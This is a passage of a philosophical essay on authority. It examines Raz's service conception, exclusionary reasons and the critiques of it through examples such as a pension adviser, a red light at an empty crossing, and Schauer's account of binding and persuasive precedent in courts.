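A government's authority over traffic differs from Helen's case, although the reply seems to rule out both. Once a government has announced that everybody must drive on the left, drivers know as well as it does which side to use. McBride leaves readers to explain the difference as an exercise, but Raz's wording suggests an explanation. He said that the thesis is not met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's view, and that view does not depend on the expert's giving the instruction. The index fund was already the better choice before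 Helen mentioned it, whereas the left became the correct side of the road only when an authority chose it. Raz's main examples of real practical authority are coordination and drawing exact boundaries where reasons leave them vague, as when a government sets a speed limit at 30 miles an hour although 29 or 31 would have done as well.

This narrows the service conception considerably. Edith's knowledge of pumps gives Nora reason to believe her about the price of a pump, but on Raz's later view, that knowledge alone would not give Nora a duty to pay the amount Edith named. Nora would have that duty only if Edith's award did something a correct opinion could not, such as end the dispute.

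The weakness in Raz's reply is that he treats doing better as a matter of knowing better, when the normal justification thesis is about how well people *conform* to their reasons. Nora already agrees with Helen about the index fund, but she would still be £23,000 better off if she thought of Helen's word as an order, because an order might stop her selling in a panic. The sleeper may also know that he should get up. Raz could fall back on his statement, repeated in 2010, that meeting the thesis is not always enough for authority. That would deal with the counterexample, but it would not explain what Helen lacks, and Darwall offers an explanation.

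### An authority who is never wrong

Himma tests the link between judgment and authority by imagining somebody who always knows what morality requires and always directs exactly that. You would be obliged to do everything she told you, but you would have the same obligations if she said nothing. Himma adds that most philosophers, including religious ones, deny that even God could create moral obligations simply by issuing commands, so it would be surprising if a well-informed human could.

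He accepts that a traffic directive changes what people ought to do, but only because other drivers will follow it. In his view, disobeying it is wrong because it endangers them, and the disobedience itself is not a further wrong. On this point he is more skeptical of authority than Raz was in 2010, who took coordination to be one of its clearest cases.

Himma also connects authority with punishment. If a neighbour's child steals from you, she has wronged you, but ordinarily the right to punish her belongs to her parents, because she owes them obedience. Being right about what somebody should do does not make them owe you obedience or entitle you to punish them. Even if Helen never made a mistake, she would have no right to fine Nora £50 for leaving her money in the bank.

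Himma also does not think that self-interest normally justifies Nora in giving up her own judgment. If Nora can get the benefits of Helen's expertise by giving Helen's instructions great weight, she should do that and keep the right to overrule them. He allows exceptions when the subject knows that the authority is infallible and sincere, or when she knows that she is hopeless at judging her own interests. Nora's record of panic selling brings her fairly close to the second exception. Himma concedes that how often people can safely second-guess an authority is an empirical question.

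Himma's most vivid example compares two imaginary countries. In Coercia, the officials are infallible and their laws require exactly what people have most reason to do. They also regard their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them, and the subjects would overthrow them if they could. The officials of Consentia are elected and consult the public on anything important, but their judgment is no better than anybody else's. If the normal justification thesis is sufficient for legitimacy, Coercia's government is legitimate, while the thesis gives no support to Consentia's. Himma thinks this is backwards. He also objects that the thesis would let a wise enough government regulate its citizens' sex lives and, because it sets no limit on penalties, execute people for parking in front of a fire hydrant.

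### Decisions that people make together

Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, had already developed the complaint that Coercia's subjects have no say. He judges his doctor and his guitar teacher by their results. He does not care whether the doctor reads the medical literature herself or asks a colleague who has read it, or whether the teacher learned to teach from books or from experience. With governments, people also care how officials reach decisions. They object to decisions made in secret even when the decisions are good, and good laws do little to make a government legitimate if it gives part of the population no say.

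Hershovitz gives several reasons for this. Governments affect so much of people's lives that someone with no part in political decisions has less control over her own life. Moral experts are also harder to identify than medical ones, so letting people decide as equals shows them respect. And in a democracy, ideally, the citizens bind themselves, much as a football team does when it decides together which tournament to enter. He does not claim that all the citizens have consented. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". A government can therefore pass Raz's test and be illegitimate, or fail it and be legitimate. This has limits, because a fair procedure that regularly led to disasters would undermine the values that made it worth having.

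Raz partly agreed. He wrote that the value of participation "may justify putting up with some shortfall in other dimensions of performance", but he still thought that democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to produce sound decisions. Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound decisions cannot fully explain this legitimacy and that the moral quality of the procedures must count for its own sake.

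A defender of Raz might try to fit procedure into the thesis. If citizens have a reason to comply with the results of fair elections, then obeying an elected government helps them conform to that reason. Hershovitz replies that this would make the thesis empty, because it could absorb any theory of legitimacy that turned out to be true. He also argues that the thesis is about a directive's subject matter, so a law on prescription drugs passes the test if it helps people make better decisions about drugs, whether or not a parliament debated it properly.

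### When deciding matters more than deciding well

In *The Limits of Razian Authority*, Tucker (2012) thinks both critics attacked the wrong part of Raz's theory. He rejects Himma's charge that the theory sets no limits on what an authority may regulate, because Raz did set limits, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Tucker finds Hershovitz's argument stronger, but thinks Hershovitz should have directed it at those limits instead of the normal justification thesis.

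The clearest such limit is the independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is "better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". Raz thought that people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose, and that these choices can lose their value when somebody else makes them. He therefore held that a government should not choose people's careers or friends, even if it would choose better than they would.

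Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Most members don't care about the toys, so they lose nothing important by leaving the decision to the board. If making that decision were an important exercise of autonomy for some member, the condition might not be met for her. Likewise, Nora loses little if Helen chooses between two similar funds. It would be different if Helen told her to sell the café at sixty or to stop supporting her brother. Those decisions would still be Nora's to make, even though Helen might decide better.

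The independence condition gives Raz a reasonable answer to Himma about sex lives, but none about the fire hydrant, because the condition concerns which matters an authority may decide, not how it may enforce its decisions. It does not answer Darwall either. Raz had used the value of choosing for oneself to explain why a cooking teacher cannot insist that a student follow his instructions. Darwall then imagined a student who only wants to cook as well as possible, and still thought the teacher had no right to insist. His pension case similarly assumes that the value of making his own choices does not outweigh his reasons to follow the expert.

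The independence condition protects decisions that people make for themselves, which are not the decisions that concern Hershovitz. A citizen who votes on the rate of income tax is not deciding for herself, even if her side wins. Raz would need to add that some matters are better decided together, even if the decisions are somewhat less accurate. That would naturally extend the condition, which already accepts worse decisions for the sake of who makes them. Raz and Hershovitz would still disagree about how much worse the decisions could be, and Hershovitz suspects that he would accept worse ones than Raz would.

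### Knowing who has authority

Raz's other limit is the knowability condition, that "to exist authorities must be knowable". People can benefit reliably from an authority only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what they have been directed to do. If Nora obeyed advisers at random, she would obey a good one only by luck. How much checking this requires depends on the stakes, so Nora should check more carefully when someone wants to direct her pension than when someone recommends a brand of coffee.

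Star and Delmas use the condition to defend Raz against the natural suspicion that their life coach has authority only because the client hired him. A stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you might also arrive with an instruction that could change your life. Darwall could say that only the coach has authority, because only he has an agreement with you. Raz can say that you have good grounds for trusting the coach and none for trusting the stranger. But Star and Delmas worry about how strong the condition should be. If it is too weak, the authority seems to have no practical authority at all, and if it is too strong, the authority is only an expert whom people should believe.

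Kirby asks whether the subject must believe that the authority is legitimate. Raz's claim that people who follow an authority still rely on their own judgment suggests that she must. But in "Disagreement in Politics" (1998), Raz held that a government founded on sound principles has authority even over citizens who reject those principles, and he gave Nazis and religious extremists as examples of people whom governments are needed to control. Kirby concludes that Raz must either require belief, which leaves the government with no authority over people who sincerely reject it, or accept that some people are subject to an authority that, in their own judgment, they should reject.

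One possible solution is to require only that people could, in principle, come to see that the authority is justified. Kirby thinks this requires too little. He supposes that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick was right about politics, and that his rival John Rawls studied Nozick's theory carefully and still found it unconvincing. Rawls might have accepted it if he had started with different beliefs, but Kirby replies that his dog might accept it too if it were a libertarian philosopher. Another possible solution is to say that a government may restrain people who remain unconvinced without having authority over them. Kirby points out that it could not then punish them for breaking the law, because the law never bound them. The problem is much less serious for Helen, since anyone who doubts her can find another adviser.

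Placani doubts that even a willing and careful subject can satisfy the knowability condition. She relies on Raz's own distinction between believing something and accepting it, in the sense of having sufficient reason to act as if it were true. Some philosophers say that scientists accept theories as a basis for research without believing them. The normal justification thesis is about what happens if Nora *accepts* Helen's instructions as binding. Placani argues that this can give Nora a reason to act as if Helen had authority, but not a reason to believe that she does, which the knowability condition requires.

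Raz could reply that legitimacy consists in meeting his conditions, so evidence that Helen meets them is evidence that she is legitimate. Placani's argument works only if legitimacy involves something more, which is what Darwall was trying to show. Placani's two further doubts do not depend on this. Nora may have no common measure for comparing a larger pension with the value of running her own affairs. What she has most reason to do may also be too vague for her to tell whether Helen is bringing her closer to it. Raz can accept that nobody has authority over Nora in such cases, but a government held to the same test would lose authority over many of the questions people disagree about most.

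### What Helen could complain about

Nora's money is still in the bank, and Helen is annoyed. On Darwall's view, Helen may be right that Nora is making a mistake, but Nora has not wronged her by leaving the money there, and would not have wronged her by disbelieving her either. *Theoretical Anarchism* reports that Darwall thinks our reasons to believe what people tell us ultimately rest on facts such as their reliability, not on any standing to demand belief. According to Raz's 2010 reply, Helen has a claim to be believed, in the sense that Nora ought to believe her about the fund because she is an expert, but she has no claim to be obeyed.

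Himma would give Helen a claim to be taken very seriously, but Nora may still overrule her. Star and Delmas are the most generous to Helen. They would say that Nora ought to obey if Helen knows what is best for her and Nora has good grounds for trusting Helen, even if nobody could blame Nora for refusing. Hershovitz allows that doctors and music teachers may have legitimate authority just by meeting Raz's test, so he could give Helen more authority than Raz did.

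Helen's position would change if she ran a joint pension scheme for a dozen cafés and told every owner to pay in by the fifth of the month, so that she could buy for all of them at once and save on fees. The fifth is no better than the sixth until she picks it. On Raz's account, she could then have a claim to be obeyed about the date, but still only a claim to be believed about the fund.

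## A red light at an empty crossing: whether to set one's own reasons aside

Nora locks up the café at two in the morning and walks home. At the last crossing, the sign shows "Don't Walk". The road is straight and well lit, she can see a quarter of a mile in each direction, and nothing is moving. There is no police officer to fine her and no child to copy her. If she waits, she will get home a minute later.

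Donald Regan and Frederick Schauer discussed pedestrians in this position. Hurd's *Challenging Authority* begins with a driver at a red light on a deserted boulevard at the same hour. She observes that most of us would wait, and would feel some guilt if we drove on, as though the light were an order and not just bad advice.

This case is harder for Raz than Edith's award or Helen's deadline, which both benefited the people who followed them. Tonight the red light prevents no collision, and Nora has nobody to coordinate with. If the light still excludes her reasons for crossing, she will wait at the kerb without any benefit. If it doesn't, perhaps it never excluded any reasons, and on busier nights she was only giving it a lot of weight.

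### Wolff's objection to obeying

The anarchist Robert Paul Wolff would object only if Nora waited in order to obey the sign. His *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) argues that no authority can be legitimate, because a legitimate authority would be entitled to have people act on its judgment, while moral autonomy requires them to act on their own.

Gur (2024) explains in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that this is an *a priori* claim, meant to hold for any state, however good. Other philosophers merely find the arguments for a duty to obey the law unconvincing. Gur counts Raz as a moderate member of this group because Raz denied a general obligation to obey the law. Wolff did not think that people must actively resist the state.

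Raz accepted that autonomy matters as much as Wolff said, but thought people could exercise it by deciding whose directives to follow, as Nora did when she agreed to let Edith settle the bill. Perry (1989) thinks this defeats the claim that obeying an authority is always irrational, as he explains in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*. If Nora has good reason to think someone else's judgment is more reliable than hers, it would be odd to call her irrational for relying on it. In *What is the problem with authority*, Owens accepts that Raz identified an important question, but thinks he missed a narrower and perhaps harder one about obedience.

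Gur thinks that Raz's reply, even if it succeeds, does not remove the tension between authority and autonomy, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Nora runs her own life partly by choosing which rules to live by and partly by deciding what to do at each kerb, and committing to a rule leaves her less to decide at the kerb. This seems right, and it is a problem for Wolff, because if autonomy can give Nora a reason to let someone else decide, autonomy alone cannot rule out authority in advance. But the loss can be serious. Gur quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who found that many people would give what they took to be painful electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. Milgram thought the most far-reaching effect of submitting to authority was the "disappearance of a sense of responsibility".

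Hurd turns Wolff's moral objection into one about rationality. Suppose somebody orders Nora to stand on her head. If the order alone could make this rational, it would be rational to do anything on command, including flying a kamikaze mission. If something else makes it rational, such as the good it does, Nora is ignoring what matters if she acts only because of the order. Hurd compares this to the theological question of whether actions are right because God commands them or whether God commands them because they are right.

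Raz can answer that obedience has two stages. Nora first uses ordinary reasons to judge whether an authority is legitimate and acting within its powers. If it is, she then follows its directives without reconsidering their merits. A stranger who tells her to stand on her head fails at the first stage. Hurd asks why it would be rational for Nora to stop examining the reasons after that. Nora may have decided years ago that the council should run the traffic lights, but tonight she can see for herself whether the road is clear.

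### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz's answer depends on how much work it takes to find out that an authority is wrong. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he distinguished clear mistakes from great ones and illustrated the difference with the example of adding up a long list of numbers.

Suppose an accountant adds up the café's takings for June, thirty figures in whole pounds, and reports £17,412.50. Nora can see at a glance that this is wrong, because whole numbers never add up to a fraction. The mistake may be only 50p. Now suppose he reports £17,412 when the correct total is £16,412. This mistake is two thousand times larger, but Nora would have to add up the figures again to find it.

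Nora might therefore decide to accept his totals unless they are wrong by more than £500. But to apply that exception she would need to know the correct total, so she would have to do the addition herself every month and would lose the time she hoped to save by hiring an accountant. She also adds less reliably than he does, so when their totals differ by more than £500, the mistake is more likely to be hers, and "correcting" him would usually make things worse. An exception for clear mistakes, such as a fraction in a sum of whole numbers, avoids both problems because she can see that the total is wrong without doing the addition.

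Raz concluded that authorities could still do their job if their directives did not bind when clearly wrong, because finding a clear mistake "does not require going through the underlying reasoning". Perry notes that Raz declined to say whether authority is limited in this way. If it is, Nora may cross. She can see that there are no cars without knowing how the traffic engineers timed the lights. In thick fog, or just before a blind bend, she would have to guess how fast an unseen car might be travelling and whether it could stop. She is probably bad at this, so the light should replace her own estimate in those conditions.

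Perry thinks the distinction is a matter of degree. A possible mistake may be easy to notice but hard to confirm, or hard to notice but certain once pointed out. Finding even a clear mistake takes some understanding of the subject. Nora, for example, has to know how whole numbers behave. He therefore suggests asking how sure a person should be that an authority is wrong before she stops deferring to it. If the authority is only slightly better than she is and sometimes erratic, being fairly sure may be enough. University committees that hear tenure appeals often use a stricter standard, and let a decision stand unless it is *manifestly* wrong, even if they would have decided differently.

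This is still compatible with Raz's normal justification thesis, since people should use whichever threshold leads them to conform best to their reasons. Perry adds that a higher threshold may be worth having just because it saves people the trouble of checking. But a person with a threshold is still monitoring the merits, and Raz's account requires that she can do this without reopening the whole question each time.

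### Extra weight, or a useful clue

Perry also describes reweighting reasons, a milder kind of second-order reason than exclusionary ones. Nora could have a reason to give some of her reasons more or less weight than they seem to deserve, rather than no weight at all.

Nora can let the sign at a crossing affect her decision and still weigh the reasons herself. Suppose saving a minute counts 4 for crossing, and the danger, as she sees it, counts 1 for waiting. She knows that people underestimate traffic, so when the sign is against her she triples the danger she sees. Crossing still wins by 4 to 3. On a wet night the danger looks like 2, which she triples to 6, so she waits, although she would have crossed on her first impression.

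Raz considered a version of this in which he treats the authority's case as 20 percent stronger than it looks to him. When the extra weight brings him round to the authority's view, his rate of mistakes falls to the authority's. In the remaining cases he still acts on his own judgment, which is less reliable, so he would do better to defer in those as well. Perry accepts this for the sake of argument, though he says it is not obviously true. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, points out that Raz assumes no other relevant information is available. People who still disagree after adding the extra weight often know something that the authority didn't. Nora still disagrees with the sign on the dry night because she can see the road, while the sign runs on a timer.

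Reweighting also has uses where nobody is deferring to an expert. Perry suggests that it may explain the presumption of innocence. A criminal court may have enough evidence to believe the defendant is guilty and still acquit, because it considers convicting an innocent person the worse mistake and so demands stronger proof.

Regan regarded rules as indicators of reasons that people already have. On this view, Nora should usually follow the red light, because in most conditions it is a better guide than her quick look. When she knows that it is wrong in a particular case, it no longer indicates anything and she should cross. Regan agreed with much of Raz's account of authority, but his main disagreement, as Perry reports it, was that the account could not show that subjects of even a legitimate authority have a duty to obey.

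Hurd reaches a similar conclusion about the law as a whole. She thinks the idea of a command that excludes other reasons is incoherent. Laws could coherently work like requests, but she finds no argument that they create specifically legal obligations in that way. Any authority they have must therefore be the authority of good advice. The "Don't Walk" sign may be good evidence that a silent tram is coming or that drivers race on this road. If Nora has considered these possibilities and can see that neither is true tonight, she should cross.

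These views handle the empty crossing easily but have more trouble with directives that do not report anything. Helen's choice of the fifth of the month was not evidence that the fifth was already the best day to pay. Regan and Hurd can reply that once Helen had chosen it, each owner had an ordinary reason to pay when the others did, and her announcement was good evidence of that reason. Edith's award is harder, because if Nora and Frank treat it only as evidence, they can each average it with their own estimate and still disagree.

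### Habits and dispositions

Nora might also wait without weighing her reasons or excluding any of them. Gur describes a law-abiding attitude that lies between weighing and excluding, and is partly formed before she reaches the crossing. On his account, law should shape people's settled dispositions as well as the reasons they consider when deciding. A law-abiding Nora feels an inclination to wait that doesn't depend on her calculations at the kerb. It is strong enough to resist impatience and wishful thinking, but it can give way when obedience would be seriously wrong.

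Such a person will probably wait at the empty crossing. She gains nothing by waiting tonight, but she has good reason to be someone who waits. If a man collapsed on the far pavement, she would cross at once. Psarras (2025), in *Pre-emptive reasons, dispositions, and the authority of law*, stresses that this model is incompatible with Raz's preemption thesis. A disposition can make Nora resist her reasons for crossing, but those reasons still count.

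Quigley prefers an automatic habit of obedience. He agrees with Raz that people can't stop to think about every law, but points out that they can't think about every turning on the way to work either, and manage by habit. A commuter takes her usual route without thinking until she hears about roadworks, then works out another. A good tennis player doesn't deliberate over each shot, which would make her play worse, but she stops herself from smashing the next ball at an opponent who has just been injured. Such habits are trainable and automatic, and unusual circumstances can interrupt them. A habit of obeying traffic laws makes drivers react faster and keeps them from acting on bad ideas that seem clever, but they can override it when somebody needs to get to hospital.

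On most nights Nora would therefore wait without thinking. Tonight she has noticed how empty the road is and started to think, and on Quigley's account no reason is excluded once she does. She may consider that crossing would weaken a useful habit, which could matter on a night when she is tired and there *is* a car. This gives her a small reason to wait, whatever the sign requires, but if it isn't enough, she should cross.

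Quigley argues that this habit serves people better than exclusion would, by Raz's own test. Someone with no expertise can find out by accident that a law is wrong for her case. In one of his examples, a government has sensibly divided the country into districts during a pandemic and forbidden travel between them. Your sister lives a few streets away, across a district boundary. She is ill with something else and can't get proper care. You know nothing about epidemics, and the policy may be a good one, but you know that the boundary had to go somewhere and that the officials who drew it didn't have your sister's situation in mind.

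Raz could treat this as a clear mistake, but Quigley changes the example to make it less clear. Suppose your sister lives three hours away, and you would have to stop for petrol and perhaps spend the night in a hotel. It isn't obvious that the journey is justified, but you have good reason not to dismiss the idea. Quigley calls such directives suspicious and thinks the sensible response is to consider everything you can find out, including how reliable the government has been. But then, to find out whether the government has authority over you here, you are weighing the reasons that its authority was supposed to exclude.

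His other main example is the advice on masks that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency told most healthy people not to wear masks, but it also wanted to save masks for medical staff, who would wear them whether or not they were infected. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had no medical training, pointed out in the *New York Times* that this made little sense, and the agency changed its advice in April 2020. A Razian can fairly reply that noticing an agency has contradicted itself is like noticing the 50p, because nobody has to redo the virology. The contradiction also bears on whether the agency is reliable, which people must be free to consider if they are to know who has authority over them.

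The pandemic journey is more awkward for Raz, and his best defence is to ask what sets off the interruption. A driver who is late is quick to see circumstances as unusual. If a strong desire to break a rule also makes people notice reasons for breaking it, habits will fail when people most need them. Quigley suggests that a person could disobey only when she is, say, 75 percent sure that the authority is wrong, and adds that a bias too strong for this remedy would also distort the judgments about who has authority that Raz's account requires. But people can often make those judgments in advance. Nora agreed to accept Edith's decision before she knew what it was, and so before she had £100 at stake.

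Edith's award also shows how much habit leaves unexplained. Nora had never been to arbitration before, so she had no habit of paying awards, and the £950 made her stop and think. If no reasons are excluded once she does, she is free to weigh her bank holiday takings again. Quigley's account is about obedience to the state, and it describes ordinary traffic very well, but it does not explain how two people can settle a dispute they both keep thinking about.

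### Do exclusionary reasons do any work?

Perry, Gur and Quigley offer substitutes for exclusion, but Himma (2024) thinks no substitute is needed. In *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* ("otiose" means serving no purpose), he argues that good reasoning never requires an exclusionary reason, because ordinary weighing can always reach the same decision.

Himma goes back to the examples with which Raz introduced the idea in 1975. In one, Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. She has had an exhausting day and doesn't trust her judgment, so she turns it down without deciding whether it is a good one. Raz thought that she had a reason not to act on the merits. Himma replies that considering an offer is an action, with ordinary reasons for and against it, and that exhaustion is a good reason against. Hurd had objected to the same example in 1991. She thought Ann's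 tiredness was evidence that Ann had probably miscalculated, which is a reason to doubt her conclusion, not to set aside a sound one.

In one example, a commanding officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy weighty reasons to refuse, and he replies that it isn't for him to decide. Himma says that Jeremy could simply treat the order as a very strong reason that only something exceptional, such as a gross injustice, could outweigh. This would also fit military law better, since the US Uniform Code of Military Justice does not require soldiers to obey every order.

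Himma adds that Raz presented exclusion as a "proposal" and never showed that these cases need it. People made and kept promises for thousands of years before Raz invented the concept, so they can hardly have needed it to reason well. And a person who uses it has to work out which reasons an order excludes, which complicates an already difficult decision.

The point about history is weak. People spoke grammatically before anyone wrote a grammar, and "It's not for me to decide" is an everyday phrase. Himma's argument about Ann is stronger, since both he and Hurd can explain her decision without exclusion. The best reply to him is that assigning a reason a single weight can't have the same effect as excluding some reasons and not others.

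Suppose Owen, Ruth's manager, tells her to stay at the front desk until six. She has an £80 concert ticket, which gives her a reason of weight 8 to leave early. A visitor is struggling to get a pushchair up the front steps, which gives her a reason of weight 3 to leave the desk for a moment. Owen's order seems to rule out going to the concert but not helping the visitor. If the order were just a reason with a weight, it would have to weigh more than 8 to keep her from the concert and less than 3 to let her help, which is impossible. If the order instead excludes her own plans from consideration but not other people's needs, that explains both results. Himma could say that the order weighs more against going to the concert than against helping with the pushchair. But he would then need a reason that changes how much other reasons count, which is a second-order reason of the kind Perry described.

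Moore pronounced the concept dead in a lecture at a conference in memory of Raz, held in London in October 2023. Part of his complaint is that "excluding" a reason could mean three things. It could mean that Nora must not make her hurry her reason for crossing, which is what Raz intended, that her hurry no longer counts towards whether crossing is right, or only that she shouldn't think about it.

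Moore argues that Raz's meaning fits authority badly, because commanders and legislators care about what people do and are normally indifferent to their motives. The second meaning is closer to how most people think about orders and promises, but Moore believes they are wrong, because a good reason doesn't stop being good when somebody gives an order. (Raz agreed with him about this.) In Moore's view, the opposing reasons always count and usually lose. He illustrates this with a comparison that Raz suggested. Someone below a dam sees no water until it spills over the top, but all the water behind the dam has helped to raise the level.

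Moore does find a use for the third meaning. Once people have made a decision or taken good advice, they often have reason not to keep going over it, since doing so takes time and they may be in a worse state to decide than before. But he calls it "a kind of magical alchemy" for Raz to turn a reason not to think about something into a reason not to act on it.

Ehrenberg (2013), in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*, suggests an answer to the point about motives. A police officer who sends a driver on a detour may mention the roadworks, the fine and her own authority, and she doesn't care which persuades him. But if the driver accepts that she is entitled to direct traffic, he will let her instruction settle which way he goes. Ehrenberg concludes that the law requires only compliance, and that it is people who accept its authority who exclude reasons, in their own reasoning. An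 authority's indifference to motives therefore doesn't show that its subjects have nothing to exclude.

There is also a reply to the charge of alchemy. Suppose Nora goes over the coffee machine bill again one night and concludes that she should pay £850. A reason not to think about the bill can't help her now, because she already has. She still needs to know whether she may *act* on her conclusion, and only Raz's version of exclusion answers that. Moore could say that she should distrust sums she does in the middle of the night, but she would still owe Frank £950 if she did them again after breakfast and got the same answer.

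Raz had claimed since 1975 that exclusionary reasons best explain preemption, but in an unpublished paper of 2021, near the end of his life, he wrote that he would "remain non-committal" on the question. He could do so without giving up preemption, since directives might replace some of a person's reasons even if Raz's account of how they do so was wrong.

### Making a rule and following it

The council that put up the sign had a different decision to make from Nora's. If the sign had read "Don't walk unless it is safe", the people who most need it would have thought the exception applied to them. People who cross a road usually think it is safe, including the man who has had six pints and the teenager looking at her phone. An exception for people with good judgment would fail in the same way, because the drunk man would think his judgment was good.

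Suppose that a sign without exceptions wastes a few hundred minutes of sober people's time each year and prevents one serious accident. The council would be right to put it up and to want everybody to obey it, including people who feel sure it is safe to cross. Nora can agree with this, and might have voted for the sign herself. But she is sober, she has looked both ways, and waiting tonight will not prevent an accident.

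Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, and Schauer both pointed out that it can be rational to impose a rule and demand that people follow it in every case, even though it is not rational for each of them to do so. Alexander called this "the gap". It arises because the council has to choose one rule for everybody who will ever use the crossing, while Nora has to decide only what to do now, and she knows things about tonight that the council couldn't have known. The gap can exist even if the council and Nora have the same values and neither makes a mistake.

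Raz can narrow the gap by pointing out that the drunk man feels as certain as Nora does. If her feeling of certainty is all she has to go on, she should trust it no more than she would trust his, and wait. This argument is good in fog but poor on a clear night, when she can also see a quarter of a mile of empty road.

The council can also give her an ordinary reason to wait. If the fine for crossing is £50 and she has a one in ten chance of getting caught, crossing costs her £5 on average, which is a lot to pay to save a minute. But then she is only weighing a threat, and the fine gives her no reason to wait when she can see that nobody is watching. This is why a council might prefer citizens with Gur's dispositions or Quigley's habits, who will usually wait at two in the morning without a police officer. Ehrenberg notes that Alexander denied in 1990 that laws give people exclusionary reasons,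 but left open whether people should treat laws as if they did. Treating laws this way would suit the council, but it is harder to see how it would benefit Nora tonight.

The same asymmetry makes it awkward to punish her. If magistrates let off everyone who turned out to be right about the road, people would learn that the real rule was "Don't walk unless it is safe". So the magistrates have a reason to fine Nora £50 even if they would have crossed themselves. Ehrenberg points out that some legal systems soften this with a defence of necessity, which allows a defendant to argue that breaking the law was the lesser of two evils. Nora could use it if she had crossed to help the man who collapsed, but not if she had only wanted to get home a minute sooner.

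## Courts that follow other courts: Schauer on binding and persuasive authority

The magistrates who might fine Nora answer to higher courts, which have already ruled on much of traffic law. A magistrate has to apply those rulings, even any she thinks are foolish. Lawyers call such rulings binding or mandatory authority. They also cite many sources that no judge has to follow, such as textbooks and foreign judgments, and call these persuasive authority. Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, argued that the phrase "persuasive authority" contradicts itself, and that even a mandatory authority need not always prevail.

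### A judge who thinks Cardozo was wrong

In 1916, New York's highest court decided *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* Donald MacPherson had been injured when a wheel of his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer, because it had no contract with MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that an injured consumer did not need privity, the legal term for a direct contractual link. In Schauer's account, Cardozo thought this rule was the fairest, the most efficient, or the best in some other way, and he would have decided differently if he hadn't.

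A hypothetical Judge Walsh sits in a lower New York court ten years later. A woman bought a stove from a shop, it exploded, and she is suing the manufacturer. Walsh has read Cardozo's opinion and disagrees with it. He thinks she should sue the shop, which could then recover the money from the manufacturer. But he must let her claim go ahead because Cardozo's court held that consumers can sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it. Walsh's reason is that ruling, rather than Cardozo's arguments about manufacturers and their customers.

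Schauer calls reasons like Cardozo's substantive. A substantive reason works only for someone who believes it. Schauer eats spinach, for example, because he believes it is good for him. Walsh's reason is what Hart calls content-independent. Schauer illustrates the difference with bridge and golf. He learned from a book that leading away from a king at bridge is usually a mistake, but he now understands why and could explain it without mentioning the book. When asked why golfers should hold the club so that the right thumb and forefinger point at the right shoulder, he can only answer that every golf book he has read says so.

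Schauer argues against the idea of "persuasive authority" on the ground that a source cannot have authority over a judge *by* persuading her. If a source has authority over her, she has a reason to follow it because of where it comes from, even if she finds its reasoning weak. When she is persuaded, she follows the reasoning itself, which she could have heard from anyone. A New Jersey judge who reads Cardozo's opinion and becomes convinced that privity is a bad requirement has learned something from him, as Schauer did from the bridge book, and her citation credits him for the idea.

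Schauer accepts that a judge can have both kinds of reason. Suppose the New Jersey judge starts out 40 percent confident that consumers should be able to sue. Cardozo's arguments raise her confidence to 60 percent, and the reputation of his court raises it to 75. According to *Constitutional Cases, Foreign Law and Theoretical Authority* (Doyle, 2016), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron understands persuasive authority in roughly this way, as weight that depends partly on the argument and partly on the source. On that understanding the phrase is loose but not contradictory, though it obscures the fact that only the last 15 points depend on who wrote the opinion.

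### Sources a judge may ignore

Schauer prefers to call persuasive authorities optional. A federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the US Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above hers. She may use or ignore the *Harvard Law Review*, the High Court of Australia and the appeals courts for other regions. Astrology, the *National Enquirer* and private conversations with her brother are prohibited, in the sense that citing them would embarrass her professionally. Schauer suspects that the line between permitted and prohibited sources matters more than the line between optional and mandatory ones, because it determines which arguments lawyers can make.

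The lines between forbidden and optional authority, and between optional and mandatory authority, move over time. English courts once refused to let anyone cite a living author. This practice began to fade when the House of Lords cited Arthur Goodhart in 1945. No rule requires a Massachusetts lawyer to cite Liacos's *Handbook of Massachusetts Evidence*, but the state's two appeal courts have cited it more than a thousand times. Schauer thinks a lawyer would have to be brave or foolhardy to argue a point of evidence there without addressing it.

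Schauer's best example of a judge following a source she could ignore comes from securities law. The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, does not have to follow the Second Circuit, which covers New York and hears much of the litigation about Wall Street. But a Tenth Circuit judge may trust the Second Circuit's grasp of the subject more than her own. She may then follow its decisions even if she can't evaluate the reasoning, and even if she suspects that a particular decision is wrong. Schauer compares her to a trial court that relies on an expert witness. She is persuaded by the source's expertise rather than its argument, so this is real authority, although she chose it. Schauer notes the similarity to Raz's service conception, since the judge expects to get securities law right more often by following the Second Circuit than by working it out herself.

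Doyle asks how a source can be authoritative if judges can opt into treating it that way. An authority someone has chosen can still bind them. Nora chose Edith as her arbitrator, but after that she could not decide to pay less than the award. The Tenth Circuit judge has made no promise to anyone, so the answer depends on how she chooses. If she decides to follow the Second Circuit before she knows what it has held, its decision may change hers. But if she reads every circuit's holding and then adopts the view she already liked, her choice only adds a citation.

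Doyle himself argues that sources like this have theoretical authority, which bears on what people should believe. On his account, an expert's word excludes your own half-informed reasons for belief, but only until you know as much as the expert. A visitor to Cork should believe a local who tells him where the station is. If he then sees on a map that it is in the opposite direction, the local no longer has any authority over him on the subject. When two eminent translators of Aristotle disagree, a reader can only study the passage for himself. He still starts from their translations, but their authority over him fades as he learns. A judge is in a similar position when two expert courts disagree.

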